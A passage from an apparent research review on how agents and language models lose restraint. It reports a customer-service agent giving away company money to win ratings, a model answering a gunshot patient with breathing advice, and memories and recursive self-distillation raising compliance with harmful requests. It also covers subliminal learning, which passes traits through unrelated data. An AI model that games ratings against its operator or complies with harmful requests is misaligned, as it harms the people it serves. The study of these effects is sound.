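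A customer-service simulation is the closest this research comes to intense goal pursuit. An agent handled 100 rounds of requests and remembered how customers had rated it. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly began acting against the company's interests. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings and began giving away the company's money for approval. However, feedback caused this change, and the decisive event was the addition of a rare example to the agent's memory rather than the loss of one.

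Even this may have been habit. In a related test, Shao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory in which reassuring patients had worked well. When a new patient said they had been shot, the model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. A system intensely pursuing good ratings would presumably have told the patient to call an ambulance.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, come closer to testing whether missing examples of restraint matter. They gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only, which contained many examples of how to get things done but none of when to hold back. They then asked the models to do harmful tasks on websites and in a simulated household. All seven became more likely to comply. GPT-4o's compliance rate on one web test rose from 37% to 51%. With an equally long prompt that contained no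 memories, it was 38%, so prompt length wasn't the cause.

When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. This supports the idea that an agent's behaviour in a sensitive situation depends on whether it has examples of restraint to draw on, but only for memories in a prompt, not for what a model learns in training. Some of the rise in unsafe behaviour also came from greater competence. In the household test, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the memories had taught the agent the right output format. Those agents may have been just as willing before but unable to carry out the task.

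A model trained on data full of refusals can also lose its tendency to refuse. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), a model answers a request with a short extra remark in its prompt, such as "Excellent", and then trains to give the same answer without the remark. The updated model repeats the process. The training used only 20 harmful requests, all of which the models refused or answered safely at the start. After repeated rounds, compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. Scores on mathematics and on following instructions held up.

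Tail loss doesn't explain this, because refusals were the usual response in the early data. The researchers suspect that the remark slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the shift. When the remark was "Do not help with my request", compliance didn't rise. In preliminary trials, they found that training on random harmless requests didn't make the models less safe. Those requests probably drew few refusals, so the trials suggest that a model can keep refusing after training on data that contains hardly any refusals.

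A model that agrees to everything has lost a restraint, but it may also agree to stop, so the 97% doesn't show that it is relentless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test whether it would stop. Of these results, only the refund case shows a system giving something up, and the feedback rewarded it for doing so.

A direct test of the lost-restraint argument would need two training sets of agent records that differ only in whether they include the rare cases where the agent stops. After training one model on each set, an experimenter would check that both models are pursuing a goal and not repeating a habit, then compare how much each model gives up to finish the task.

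### Dispositions that pass through unrelated data

The lost-restraint argument assumes that a training set without examples of restraint can't teach restraint. That may be wrong, because generated data can pass on a preference that appears nowhere in its content. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences. This copy named owls as its favourite animal more often than a copy trained on ordinary sequences.

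Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians, actors and chess moves. In the most striking case, a Qwen model mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary number sequences, and in about 78% after training on sequences from a model instructed to love Trump. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It was sometimes reversed, and Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from models instructed to love them.

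Skills can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered thousands of unrelated requests, and another copy of the same base model trained on the answers. The copy's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment. A Nemotron model, which has a different base, gained nothing from such training.

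A shared base seems to matter because the two models then respond similarly to the same training. As Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and a teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. But a shared base may not be strictly necessary, since Vo and colleagues also cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different architectures.

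For the disk-cleaning agent, this means that 5,000 runs in which it never stops to ask might still pass on some of its tendency to stop and ask. They could equally pass on relentlessness that a filter was supposed to remove. None of these experiments tested either possibility, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a tendency to stop when the downsides become too great.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappears when training updates all of a model's weights. It occurs with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, and its strength depends on how many weights are added. The prompt matters too. In one version, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but in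 only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

### Whether inherited traits grow

Most experiments on subliminal learning stop after one round. Vo and colleagues continued for ten, each time training a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the previous model's number sequences. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% by the tenth, even though the researchers had chosen two of the three chains because an unusually large share of their data passed the filter.

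The preference for owls faded less than the answers suggest. Without the standard introduction in their prompts, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the original owl-loving models. When the researchers added this shift to an untouched model, without the introduction, it mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers. If a disposition to pursue a goal behaved the same way, a test in the wrong setting could miss it completely.

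Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied traits that were visible in the generated text. They gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery and a general tendency to give harmful advice, and trained successive models on the output. When each generation started from the same initial model and simply imitated its predecessor's text, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. With documents instead of chat answers, traits clearly grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth in the chat experiments was hard to reproduce. In one case, increasing the number of initial examples from 24 to 26 turned growth into decline. The models whose optimism did grow ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

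The traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the initial model. This is a form of selection, because each round rewards whatever distinguishes the current model from the first one. Restarting from the initial model in each round mostly removed the growth. The models' output at first became more varied as the traits grew, and became less varied in the runs where their writing broke down. Tail loss would have reduced variety from the start. The right-wing slant in GPT-2 remains an exception because it grew without preference training, but neither experiment measured what a model would give up for its trait.
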